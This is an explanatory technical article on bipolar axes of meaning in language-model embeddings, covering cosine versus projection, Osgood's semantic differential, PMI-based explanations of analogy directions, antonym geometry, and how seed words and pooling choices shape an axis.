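# Bipolar axes of meaning in language model embeddings

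## What a bipolar axis of meaning is

A language model computes with numbers, so it represents a word, a token (a word or a fragment of one) or a whole text as a list of numbers called an embedding. This list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number, usually several hundred or several thousand. A bipolar axis of meaning is a direction in this space that runs, or is meant to run, from one meaning to its opposite, such as from bad to good, from weak to strong or from casual to formal. The two opposite meanings are called its poles. Researchers use these axes to compare a model's vectors with human judgments, and sometimes to change what a model writes.

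A static embedding is one fixed vector for a word, regardless of context. Word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) learn static embeddings from which words appear near each other in large collections of text. A language model's input table also holds static embeddings, one for each token. A hidden state is the vector that a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, computes for a token in its context at a given layer. The word "sick" has one static embedding, but its hidden state differs between "a sick child" and "a sick guitar solo" and changes from layer to layer. Anyone who says where "sick" lies between bad and good in a transformer therefore has to name the sentence and the layer.

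### Cosines and projections

Suppose a toy model with two-dimensional embeddings gives "good" the vector (5, 5) and "bad" the vector (2, 1). The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, here 5 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 15. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors, 7.07 and 2.24, gives their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For "good" and "bad" it is 0.95, so the two vectors point in almost the same direction even though the words are opposites.

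The axis depends on the difference between the vectors for "good" and "bad". In an invented two-dimensional example, "good" is (5, 5) and "bad" is (2, 1). Subtracting "bad" from "good" gives (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the axis (0.6, 0.8). A word's projection is its position along the axis, calculated as the dot product of its vector with the axis vector. For "good", that is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.0.

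| Word | Vector | Projection onto the axis | Cosine with the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (5, 5) | 7.0 | 0.99 |
| pleasant | (5, 4) | 6.2 | 0.97 |
| table | (5, 1) | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| dirty | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 0.82 |
| bad | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0.89 |

The projections put the words in the order most readers would choose, but the cosines put "table" below "bad" because a cosine divides out the length of each word's vector. A study's ranking of words can therefore depend on which of the two it reports as a word's position. Every projection in the table is positive. Zero has no special meaning on this axis, and the calculation does not identify a boundary between bad and good.

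The idea that one direction can capture a meaning is a case of the linear representation hypothesis, which proposes that neural networks encode concepts a person could name as directions in their vector spaces. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes a hidden state h that encodes the concepts C₁ to Cₙ as the sum c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (2025) traces the idea to 2013 work by Mikolov and colleagues, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" led to "queen". *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) describes two recurring forms of evidence. First, pairs of words that vary in a single concept differ by roughly the same vector, so "men" minus "women" is close to "king" minus "queen". Second, a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, recovers the value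 of the concept. Word pairs are a limited way to define concepts. For example, according to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), no pair of single tokens adequately represents untruthful versus truthful.

### The semantic differential

Psychologists placed meanings between pairs of opposites long before word vectors existed. *The Measurement of Meaning* (Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum, 1957) described a survey method called the semantic differential. A respondent sees a concept, such as FATHER, above a series of seven-step scales, each with an adjective at one end and its opposite at the other (happy–sad, hard–soft, slow–fast). The outermost steps mean "extremely", the next ones inward "quite", the next "slightly", and the middle step "neither X nor Y; equally X and Y".

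Osgood and colleagues based the questionnaire on a postulated semantic space of unknown dimensionality, in which each scale is a straight line through the origin and each concept is a point. A concept's rating on a scale is the perpendicular projection of its point onto that line. The point's direction from the origin represents the quality of the concept's meaning, and its distance from the origin represents the intensity.

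People who call something kind also tend to call it fair, so fifty scales give fewer than fifty independent facts about a concept. Factor analysis is a statistical technique used to look for a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that would account for such correlations. A scale's loading on a factor measures how closely the two are related, with 0 for no relation and 1 or −1 for a perfect one.

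Osgood and colleagues wanted to find scales without picking them to suit a theory, so they read forty nouns to about 200 students and asked them to write down the first adjective that came to mind for each. "Good" and "bad" appeared more than twice as often as any other adjective. The researchers made the most frequent answers into pairs of opposites and added a few sensory pairs such as bright–dark, for a total of 50 scales. A hundred students then rated 20 concepts, including LADY, BOULDER, SIN and TORNADO, on every scale, making 1,000 judgments each.

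Three factors stood out. Evaluation accounted for 33.8 per cent of the variance in the ratings, with loadings of 0.88 for good–bad and 0.86 for beautiful–ugly. Potency accounted for 7.6 per cent, with loadings of 0.62 each for strong–weak, large–small and heavy–light. Activity accounted for 6.2 per cent, with its highest loadings for fast–slow (0.70) and active–passive (0.59). About half of the variance lay outside these factors. Some of it was error, and the researchers assumed that some came from many narrower dimensions.

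They tested the result with two replications. In one, 40 other students saw no concepts and only matched the scales with each other. For example, they circled whichever of "relaxed" and "tense" went better with "sharp". The new loadings correlated with the old at 0.97 for Evaluation, 0.68 for Activity and 0.45 for Potency. The researchers had rotated the second solution to fit the first as closely as possible, which raises these correlations, though they argued that no rotation would have made unrelated data agree. The other replication took its scales from *Roget's Thesaurus* to avoid the many evaluative adjectives that free association had produced. With 76 scales and 100 students, Evaluation, Potency and Activity again dominated.

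Some of the difficulties they reported matter for embeddings too. The three factors are mathematically independent, but few actual scales measure only one of them. Good, strong and active tend to go together in people's ratings, and it was hard to find potency or activity scales free of evaluation. What counts as good also depends on what is being judged. Nor does a set of ratings identify a concept, since "hero", "success", "nurse" and "sincere" get much the same profile. The method therefore captures the feeling a word carries far better than what the word refers to. Researchers have since studied whether the three factors reappear in the vectors of language models.

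An axis in an embedding space corresponds to one scale of the questionnaire. Seed words, which a researcher chooses to represent the two poles, replace the printed adjectives. A word's vector replaces the concept, and its projection onto the axis replaces the respondent's tick. Osgood and colleagues built their space from the ratings, so a point in it more or less reproduces them by construction, whereas a model's vectors come from text, so any agreement between projections and ratings is an empirical finding. An embedding axis also lacks the questionnaire's printed midpoint, which comes with words telling the respondent what it means.

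### Three claims about one direction

When researchers report that a model "has a good–bad axis", they may be making any of three claims. The most modest is that words fall along a direction in the order people would put them in. A stronger claim is that the poles are antipodal, meaning they lie in opposite directions from a neutral point, so the cosine between the two displacements is near −1. The third claim is that the model uses the direction to produce its output.

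To support the claim about order, a researcher needs to show that the projections correlate with human ratings of words that weren't used to build the axis. The five invented words above would pass this test. It also helps to compare the projections with ratings on other scales, such as good–bad. People tend to rate strong things as good, so an axis meant to measure strength might order words by how good they are and still correlate fairly well with ratings of strength.

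The claim that the poles are antipodal needs a neutral point, which can't be the midpoint between them, because any two distinct vectors are exactly opposite when measured from their own midpoint, even "good" and "Tuesday". In the toy model, the midpoint between "good" and "bad" is (3.5, 3). The displacements from it are (1.5, 2) to "good" and (−1.5, −2) to "bad", with a cosine of exactly −1. The neutral point has to come from somewhere else, for example from words that people rate as neither good nor bad. If "table" is such a word, the displacement from it to "good" is (0, 4) and the displacement to "bad" is (−3, 0), with a cosine of 0. Goodness moves a word up and badness moves it left, so they are two separate features at a right angle, even though the axis ordered the words correctly.

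This difference matters for words with mixed meanings. A word as good as "good" and as bad as "bad" would lie at (2, 5) in the toy space, far from the neutral "table" at (5, 1). On the axis the two project to 5.2 and 3.8, both well inside the poles, and a reader who saw only those numbers would mistake the ambivalent word for a mildly positive one. The questionnaire has the same problem, since its middle step can mean either "neither" or "equally". Osgood and colleagues wrote that they had so far failed to show that their polar adjectives lie at equal distances from the origin and in opposite directions on one straight line, and they allowed that one-sided scales might serve as well. Researchers have now tested this numerically for embeddings.

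To show that the model uses a direction, a researcher has to intervene in the computation, because ratings and angles can't show this. One way is steering, in which the researcher adds the direction to the model's internal vectors and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Another is to remove the component of the vectors that lies along the direction and see what the model can no longer do. A successful probe is weaker evidence, because later layers may ignore the information it reads. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites work by Marks and Tegmark in which a linear probe told true statements from false ones across many topics. That result alone shows that hidden states carry the distinction, but not whether the model uses it when it writes.

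Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the weights of a good probe and a direction for steering are different mathematical objects, even though both are lists of the same length. They also argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims. In the toy example, suppose we double the first coordinate of every vector and halve the weights by which the next layer multiplies it, so that the model's output stays the same. The displacement from "bad" to "good" changes from (3, 4) to (6, 4), while a probe with weights (3, 4) now needs weights (1.5, 4) to give the same readings. The two lists were identical, but their cosine is now 0.81.

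Some parts of a transformer permit such changes. In attention, the step where the model compares tokens with each other, many transformations of the "query" and "key" vectors leave the output unchanged. Yao and colleagues conclude that a cosine measured there describes one choice of coordinates, not a property of the model. These transformations don't affect the main stream of hidden states that runs from layer to layer, so they give no reason to distrust cosines there. Still, a cosine always depends on a choice of geometry, and in practice on a choice of origin too. For example, "good" and "bad" had a cosine of 0.95 measured from zero and 0 measured from "table".

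Successful steering does not establish the other claims either. A large enough push may change what a model writes even if ordinary words show no sensible order along the direction of the push. Two successful interventions may also test different things. Yao and colleagues point to a study by Arditi and others of how models refuse requests. The researchers used one vector, the difference between two averages, in two ways. When they added it to the hidden states, it acted as a displacement, so its length mattered. When they removed it, they first scaled it to length one, so only the line along which it lay mattered. Both interventions worked, and the researchers reported them as evidence for a single refusal direction, though each relies on a different idea of a direction.

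## Why opposites have similar vectors and still define a direction

"Hot" and "cold" occur in nearly the same contexts. For example, either could fill the gap in "the soup was too ___". Word2vec and GloVe therefore give them similar vectors, even though they are opposites. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels most of what they share, and the remainder can serve as an axis.

Suppose "hot" has the vector (3, 1) and "cold" has the vector (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.8 because they share a large first coordinate, which stands for everything the words have in common, such as being adjectives and describing physical things. Subtracting "cold" from "hot" cancels that coordinate and gives (0, 2), leaving only the second coordinate, temperature. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, quotes a definition by the linguist Murphy that fits this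 example, in which antonyms share all their contextually relevant properties except one. "Hot" and "Tuesday" differ in many properties, so their difference would mix all of those properties.

### What the difference between two word vectors measures

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what the most popular version of word2vec computes. It keeps two vectors for each word. One, w, represents the word itself, and the other, c, represents it when it serves as context, within a few positions of some other word. The dot product w · c is the score of the pair. Training raises the scores of pairs that occur in the text and lowers the scores of random pairs, with k random pairs for every real one. If the vectors have enough dimensions for each score to vary independently of the others, setting the derivative of the training objective to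 zero gives the best score for each pair:

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))]

It is 0 for a pair that occurs together exactly as often as chance predicts, and log 4, or about 1.39, for a pair that does so four times as often. Dividing P(w, c) by P(w) gives P(c|w), the probability of finding c in the context of w, so PMI is also log [P(c|w) / P(c)]. For any context word c, the difference between "hot" and "cold" therefore satisfies

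(hot − cold) · c = log [P(c|hot) / P(c)] − log [P(c|cold) / P(c)] = log [P(c|hot) / P(c|cold)]

The terms log k and P(c) cancel, so the result depends only on how much more often c occurs near one pole than near the other. The following frequencies are invented.

| Context word c | P(c given hot) | P(c given cold) | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |
| oven | 0.006 | 0.001 | 1.79 |
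| ice | 0.001 | 0.008 | −2.08 |
| dog | 0.004 | 0.001 | 1.39 |
| war | 0.0002 | 0.006 | −3.40 |

"Water" is the most frequent context in the table, but it contributes nothing to the direction because it occurs equally often with "hot" and "cold". "Oven" and "ice" contribute because each occurs more often with one of the two words, and both relate to temperature. "Dog" and "war" also contribute, but only because of the phrases "hot dog" and "Cold War". Because the direction reflects every context that separates the two words, researchers often average over several pairs of seed words.

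The equation concerns context vectors, whereas people normally use an axis to place words. In simplified models that use one vector for both roles, this difference disappears. The dot product of another word x with (hot − cold) is then log [P(x|hot) / P(x|cold)], which measures whether x is more likely to occur near "hot" or near "cold". This may not match the temperature of the thing x names. "Coat" might land on the cold side because people mention coats in cold weather, although a coat is warm.

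The equation is also exact only under conditions that real embeddings don't meet. It needs about as many dimensions as there are words, and Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words. With 1,000 dimensions, their trained vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 6 to 7 per cent, depending on k. With 100 dimensions, the gap ranged from 8 to 39 per cent. When there are too few dimensions, training fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones, so an axis between two rare words is less reliable. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) credits Li and colleagues with a later analysis that reaches the same equivalence from weaker assumptions.

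GloVe leads to nearly the same result. According to *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018), its dot products approximate the logarithms of the raw co-occurrence counts, sometimes with an added constant for each word. Subtracting "cold" from "hot" then gives the same log ratio plus a number that is the same for every context c, so the order of the contexts doesn't change.

### Why different pairs point the same way

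The derivation explains the direction from "cold" to "hot", but not why the direction from "freezing" to "boiling" should be parallel to it. For the two directions to be parallel, the ratio P(c|boiling) / P(c|freezing) must match P(c|hot) / P(c|cold) for every context word c. Earlier explanations of word analogies assumed such equalities. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives them from a model of how words co-occur.

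In this model, a word is a list of binary attributes, such as feminine or masculine, royal or non-royal, and adjective or noun, each with the value +1 or −1. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently, so two words occur together at the chance rate multiplied by one factor per attribute. In the simplest case, the factor is 1 + s if the words share the same value and 1 − s if they differ, where s is the strength of the attribute.

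If s = 0.5 for temperature and "oven" has the value +1, the temperature factor is 1.5 for "oven" with "hot" and 0.5 for "oven" with "cold". "Hot" and "cold" have the same value for every other attribute, so the other factors cancel in the ratio, which is 3. The ratio for "boiling" and "freezing" is also 3, even if they differ from "hot" and "cold" in intensity. For any context word on the cold side, the ratio is 1/3 for both pairs. Since the ratio depends only on the context word's temperature value, both pairs have the same difference vector.

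The logarithm in PMI turns a product of factors into a sum, so each word's vector is a fixed vector with one contribution per attribute added or subtracted. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have this form. Without noise, analogies such as "boiling" − "hot" + "cold" = "freezing" then hold exactly, however strong the attributes are. In embeddings built from the ratios themselves, they hold only for weak attributes of similar strength and for few dimensions, because the later dimensions encode products of attributes.

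Korchinski and colleagues compared the model with co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia, using a standard set of 19,544 analogy questions. As the model predicts, embeddings built from logarithms did better than embeddings built from raw ratios. The model's least plausible assumption is that a word exists for every combination of attributes. Analogies still worked very well without it in a simulation with 12 attributes, and so 4,096 possible words, where the researchers kept only a random 15 per cent of the words and added noise.

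They also explained the older finding that analogies persist after all direct co-occurrences of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen", are deleted from the data. With 12 attributes, this deletion changes one of the 4,096 entries in each word's row, and the other entries still carry the attribute. Accuracy on the Wikipedia data fell very little. The same reasoning answers the apparent objection that English speakers often say "hot and cold", although the model's temperature factor of 0.5 should make the two words co-occur less often. This one exceptional entry has little effect because thousands of other words carry the same attribute.

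The theory accounts for a shared direction, but it assumes that the attribute has exactly two values. A word like "table" has to take one of them, so there is no neutral point from which to test whether the poles are antipodal. The minus value also doesn't have to be an opposite meaning. The general form of the model allows one value to be rarer than the other. If royal words are a tenth as common as non-royal ones and s is again 0.5, two royal words occur together 1.5 times as often as chance, but two non-royal words only 1.005 times as often. "Non-royal" is then little more than the absence of a feature, but the model still yields a royal direction.

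Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found a similar pattern for categories. They showed that words close together in WordNet, a database that links specific terms to more general ones, occur together more often. From this they proved that in an idealized tree of categories, the leading components of the embeddings split broad branches first and finer ones later, with opposite signs on the two sides of each split. In embeddings of organisms, one component put animals on one side of zero and plants on the other. The pattern also appeared in Gemma 2B, a small Google language model. Animals and plants aren't opposites the way hot and cold are, so finding two groups on opposite sides of zero is weak evidence that their meanings are opposed.

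#### Attributes with degrees

Temperature varies continuously, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to attributes of this kind, such as the year of an event, in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They assumed that how often two words co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them on the scale. They found that the association between years falls off roughly exponentially with this distance. The resulting embeddings lie on a curve that bends through many dimensions, and the same curves appeared in the hidden states of large language models.

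An axis through a curve behaves differently from an axis through two clusters. Suppose temperature words followed the exponential rule, with "cold" at −1, "lukewarm" at 0, "warm" at 0.5 and "hot" at 1, and the dot product of two word vectors were e^(−2d), where d is the distance between the words' positions. Each vector would then have length 1.

| Word | Dot product with "hot" | Dot product with "cold" | Dot product with (hot − cold) |
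|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| warm | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| lukewarm | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| cold | 0.02 | 1 | −0.98 |

The words fall in the right order along the axis, but their spacing is wrong. "Warm" is halfway from "lukewarm" to "hot" on the scale but only a third of the way along the axis. The displacements from "lukewarm" to "hot" and to "cold" also have a cosine of 0.43, so they point partly in the same direction. A single underlying scale with a neutral word exactly in the middle can therefore produce an axis that passes the test of order but fails the test of opposite directions. This calculation assumes that the embeddings have enough dimensions to reproduce every dot product, so the cosine illustrates the model and isn't an estimate for any real embedding.

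Like the binary model, the continuous one is robust. Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia data, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Other words associated with seasons, such as "ski" and "beach", were enough to reconstruct the circle. They also showed that curves of this kind still emerge when the same data contains binary attributes. Their theory doesn't cover how a transformer adjusts a word's vector to its sentence, for instance to determine whether "May" is a month.

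### What carries over to next-token prediction

A language model learns to predict the next token, not to tell real word pairs from random ones. One part of the argument carries over anyway, and needs no approximation. At its last step a transformer has a hidden state h for the text so far and an output vector u for every token in its vocabulary. It gives each token a probability proportional to e^(h · u). Dividing the probability of "hot" by that of "cold" and taking the logarithm gives

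log [P(hot|text) / P(cold|text)] = h · (u_hot − u_cold)

The difference between the output vectors for "hot" and "cold" separates texts that favour "hot" from texts that favour "cold". If a text suits both words equally well, as "the soup was too" does, the dot product of its vector with this difference is 0. The main change from word2vec is that the context is the whole preceding text instead of one neighbouring word.

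The cosine between the two output vectors can change without affecting the model's predictions. Adding the same vector to every token's output vector leaves all predictions unchanged, because the extra term cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. In the example, adding (−3, 0) to every token's output vector turns "hot" into (0, 1) and "cold" into (0, −1). Their cosine drops from 0.8 to −1, but their difference is still (0, 2). The predictions therefore don't determine whether opposites have similar output vectors, although the training process may favour one arrangement.

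Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) asked why different pairs should share a direction in this setting in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They also described words by binary concepts. A text fixes some concepts of the next token and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so "king" and "queen" are both possible. They gave two reasons why all pairs that differ only in gender should have parallel differences.

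One argument resembles the argument for word vectors. If, in every text that leaves gender open, the odds of one gender over the other do not depend on the remaining concepts, then the vector differences between gendered word pairs must be parallel in the part of the space that such texts occupy. The condition holds when the concepts are statistically independent, but this is demanding for real language because few concepts vary independently of all the rest.

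The other reason comes from training. Some texts rule out one value of a concept, so the model has to push the probability of half the candidate tokens towards 0. Since probabilities are exponentials of dot products, they reach 0 only as the dot products grow without limit. Gradient descent, which adjusts the model's numbers in small steps, therefore keeps enlarging the differences between the output vectors, and these differences all converge on the direction that separates the two kinds of text by the widest margin. Jiang and colleagues proved this for a simplified part of the training problem. With further assumptions about the starting values, the difference between hidden states for the two kinds of text also converges on that direction.

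These proofs make the strong assumption that every combination of concepts has its own token. Real tokens can have several meanings, as when "hot" means spicy or stolen, and many combinations have no single token. In simulations that matched the theory, with three to seven concepts, the differences for one concept had average cosines between 0.97 and 1. In LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, differences for the same concept were much less aligned than in the simulations, but still more aligned than differences for different concepts, which were nearly at right angles. Jiang and colleagues suggested that an abstract concept may need more than one dimension.

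The results also concern only the final hidden states and the output vectors. They don't show that a transformer has a temperature axis in its middle layers, or that such an axis would be the same in every sentence.

### Is there a geometry of oppositeness?

People usually rate opposites as very low in similarity, while the cosine between their embeddings is moderate to high. One possible reason is that seeing "hot" next to "cold" draws attention to the single property in which they differ, whereas a cosine counts every property. When researchers compute a transformer's vector for a verb from example sentences instead of from the bare verb, its similarities move closer to human ratings, most of all for verbs with many senses. But they measured this improvement on word pairs that excluded antonyms. Giving the transformer both members of an antonym pair together didn't fix the mismatch for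 antonyms.

In the 2010s several groups treated the high cosine as a defect and corrected it. Two of their methods, counter-fitting and Attract-Repel, take trained word vectors and use lists of synonyms and antonyms to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart, while trying to preserve the rest of the space. In the example, such a method might move "hot" to (1, 3) and "cold" to (1, −3). The cosine falls from 0.8 to −0.8, but the difference, now (0, 6), points the same way as before. This correction helps programs that use cosines to find synonyms. The added separation comes from the lists, so it provides little evidence of what a model learns from text alone.

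Uncorrected vectors may already contain a mark of oppositeness that all antonym pairs share and synonym pairs lack, but it is unlikely to be a single direction. The property that separates the words changes from pair to pair, such as temperature for "hot" and "cold" or height for "tall" and "short". The order of the words in a pair is also arbitrary, and swapping them reverses the difference vector. Luisto reviews earlier work in which programs distinguished antonyms from synonyms with high accuracy, but only by using nonlinear functions of the vectors.

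Luisto's study used a collection of antonym and synonym pairs and five sets of embeddings: word2vec, GloVe, the input table of the transformer BERT, and two commercial text-embedding models from OpenAI. The spread of cosines was much the same for antonyms as for synonyms. He then computed the difference vector of each pair and added two control sets, one made by randomly re-pairing the words from the antonym pairs and the other by doing the same with the synonyms. He plotted the difference vectors with UMAP, an algorithm that places high-dimensional points on a plane while keeping near neighbours close where possible. The points formed a swirl of thin bands. Antonym pairs lay mostly apart from shuffled antonym pairs, and synonym pairs from shuffled synonym pairs, across a range of UMAP settings and different models.

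UMAP can bend and stretch the space to keep neighbours together, so a band in such a picture need not be a line in the embedding, and its direction on the page has no meaning. The swirl disappeared when Luisto measured closeness by cosine instead of ordinary distance. Cosine ignores length, so the pattern may depend more on the lengths of the difference vectors than on their directions. The pattern was also much noisier for most models without the shuffled pairs. PCA and t-SNE, two other ways of plotting the data, mostly did not show it, although the larger OpenAI model produced distinct shapes there too.

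Luisto also tried to train classifiers to tell antonym pairs from synonym pairs, with no word appearing in both the training and the test pairs. On the raw difference vectors, logistic regression, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, got between 47 and 52 per cent right, about as good as guessing. A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, got between 64 and 85 per cent. Logistic regression reached 72 to 91 per cent after the UMAP projection, but the projection had used the test pairs along with the training pairs, so Luisto doesn't treat these scores as comparable with those of ordinary classifiers. He has no explanation for the swirl. The neural network's scores are better evidence of a geometric difference between antonym and synonym pairs than the picture is, and they suggest that the two kinds of pair are separated by a curved boundary rather than along an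 axis of oppositeness.

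## How an axis is built, and how much the seed words matter

Antonym pairs do not share a single direction of oppositeness, so researchers choose separate seed words for each contrast. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) gives the example of a danger axis with "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" at one pole and "safe", "harmless" and "calm" at the other.

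The choice of seed words can easily go wrong. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) describes an earlier method that took one word per pole and added its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. For an axis from "green" to "experienced", the neighbours of "green" included "red" rather than "inexperienced". Lucy and colleagues instead used related adjectives from WordNet, about ten per pole on average.

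### From seed words to a direction

Let p₁ to pₙ be the vectors of the seed words at one pole and q₁ to qₙ those at the other. The most common method subtracts within each pair and averages the results:

a = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)

Lucy and colleagues average each pole first and then subtract, which also works when one pole has n words and the other has m:

a = (1/n) Σ pᵢ − (1/m) Σ qⱼ

When the poles have equally many words, the two formulas give the same vector, because a sum of differences equals a difference of sums. The pairing therefore has no effect, so an axis built from safe–dangerous and harmless–deadly stays the same if someone re-pairs the words as safe–deadly and harmless–dangerous. An older method, by Turney and Littman, takes a word's average cosine with the seeds at one pole and subtracts its average cosine with the seeds at the other. If every seed vector has length one, this ranks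 words in the same order as their cosine with the axis between the pole averages.

Pairing starts to matter when the researcher scales each difference to length one before averaging:

a = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) / ‖pᵢ − qᵢ‖

Now every pair counts equally, and a pair with an unusually long difference can't dominate the result.

In a 2016 study of gender in word embeddings, Bolukbasi and colleagues used the first principal component of the differences, which is the unit vector v that maximizes Σ ((pᵢ − qᵢ) · v)². Squaring removes the sign, so a pair entered in the wrong order doesn't change the result, whereas in an average it would cancel a correct pair. For the same reason, the researcher has to use the seed words to check which end of the axis is which. Squaring also gives long differences even more weight than they have in a plain average.

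Suppose the first coordinate of a two-dimensional toy space holds the intended meaning and the second holds something unrelated. If three pairs of seed words have the differences (1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 4), the last pair also differs strongly in the unrelated coordinate.

| Method | Resulting direction | Cosine with the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the differences | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 |
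| Average after scaling each to length one | (0.92, 0.40) | 0.92 |
| First principal component | (0.27, 0.96) | 0.27 |

The methods would give the same axis if all three differences pointed the same way, and their results differ more as the pairs become more uneven. Scaling isn't always better, because a short difference may be mostly noise, and scaling enlarges the noise along with the rest.

A linear classifier offers another route. It learns weights w and a constant b so that w · x + b is positive for words at one pole and negative for words at the other, and the weights then serve as the axis. In one standard version, linear discriminant analysis, the weights are

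w = S⁻¹ (p̄ − q̄)

where p̄ and q̄ are the pole averages and S is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the words within a pole scatter in each direction. If they scatter equally in all directions, w is parallel to the difference between the averages. Otherwise the classifier discounts the directions in which words of the same pole already vary a lot. For example, if the averages differ by (1, 1) and the variance within the poles is 1 along the first coordinate and 4 along the second, the weights are (1, 0.25). Their cosine with (1, 1) is 0.86. This is a case of the distinction that Yao and colleagues draw between a probe and a displacement.

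When a classifier is trained on twenty seed words in a 300-dimensional space, infinitely many flat boundaries separate the poles perfectly, and the software's settings determine which one it picks. A support vector machine (SVM) picks the boundary with the widest margin, and with one seed word per pole, its weights point exactly along the difference between the two words. *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (2019) compares linear SVMs with two other methods, Densifier and DensRay. All three rotate the whole space so that a property lies along its own coordinate, which loses no information. DensRay is more robust than Densifier because it has a formula for its solution and no settings to tune.

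### What averaging removes and what it leaves

For example, three pairs of seed words might differ by (2, 0, 1), (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, −1), where the first coordinate is the intended meaning and the other two are unrelated to it. Their average is (2, 0, 0), because the unrelated differences cancel. In real embeddings they cancel only approximately. If they are independent from pair to pair, their contribution to the average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so quadrupling the number of pairs halves it.

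The first principal component also recovers (1, 0, 0) here, but only if the software doesn't first subtract the mean of its inputs. Most software for principal component analysis subtracts it by default. Subtracting (2, 0, 0) from the three differences leaves (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, −1). Their first component is (0, 0.71, 0.71), which is at a right angle to the intended axis. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided this problem by centring each pair on its own midpoint. One word then becomes half the difference and the other becomes minus half, so the mean is already zero.

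Averaging doesn't help when all the pairs share the same unwanted difference. Suppose the third coordinate reflects how common a word is, and the positive word is more common in every pair, so all three differences are (2, 0, 1). Their average is also (2, 0, 1), and adding more such pairs would not change it. Scaled to length one, the axis is (0.89, 0, 0.45). A neutral word at (0, 0, 4) then projects to 1.79 just because it is common, while a rare but mildly positive word at (1, 0, 0) projects to only 0.89.

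A researcher can fix this by choosing seed pairs whose unwanted differences cancel out. Adding an equal number of pairs in which the negative word is more common, each with the difference (2, 0, −1), brings the average back to (2, 0, 0). This isn't always possible. Complex words tend to be rarer than simple ones, so almost any list of seeds for complexity also contrasts rare words with common ones. In that case, the researcher can at least check that the axis ranks words better than frequency alone does.

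### Vectors from a transformer

A transformer's vector for a word depends on the sentence and the layer, so a researcher has to choose both, as well as a way to combine several vectors into one (pooling).

Erk and Apidianaki took ten sentences per word from a collection of web pages and ran them through BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind. They averaged the word's hidden states over the top four layers, then over its tokens if the model had split it into several, and finally over the sentences. Lucy and colleagues also used BERT's last four layers but joined the four vectors end to end, which keeps the layers separate but makes the result four times as long. They represented each pole with 100 occurrences of its adjectives in Wikipedia.

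Averaging over sentences gives a general vector for the word, which can be compared with a static embedding. It also blurs the word's different senses, and a random sample of sentences contains mostly the most common one. Many sentences suit both poles equally well. For example, "the soup was too ___" fits both "hot" and "cold". Lucy and colleagues therefore looked for sentences that favour one pole. They hid the adjective, used BERT to estimate the probability of each word that could fill the gap, and discarded every sentence in which the antonyms were more probable on average than the synonyms. They then kept the 100 remaining sentences in which the synonyms were most probable. The method works only for adjectives that BERT represents as a single token, so they used random sentences for poles that had no such adjectives. Erk and Apidianaki used only random sentences, on the grounds that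 this kind of selection doesn't always improve the results.

BERT reads a sentence in both directions, but most current language models read from left to right. In "a sick guitar solo", their hidden state for "sick" can't reflect "guitar", which comes later. For these models, researchers usually write a prompt that puts the context before the word, or let the text continue and take the hidden state of its last token. The prompt adds its own content to the vector. Subtraction removes most of that content if both poles use the same prompt, but otherwise the axis partly measures the difference between the prompts.

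A word can also influence its own vector more than its context does. In one experiment, Lucy and colleagues replaced the occupation with "person" in Wikipedia sentences about 300 occupations, to test whether the surrounding text alone would move the vector along their axes. The axes on which "person" scored highest were much the same for every category of occupation. Differences appeared only when they compared each category with the typical use of "person", and even then the results were less intuitive than with the occupations themselves.

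### When vectors crowd together

The hidden states of a transformer tend to occupy a small part of the space, a property called anisotropy. They share a large common component, so even unrelated words have high cosine similarity. A few coordinates also take much larger values than the rest.

The common component does little harm to projections. If every word's vector is a fixed vector μ plus a part specific to that word, subtracting one seed word's vector from another's to form the axis a cancels μ. Every projection onto a still includes μ · a, but this amount is the same for all words, so their order doesn't change. The common component does more harm to cosines, because μ makes up most of every vector's length, which confines the cosines to a narrow range.

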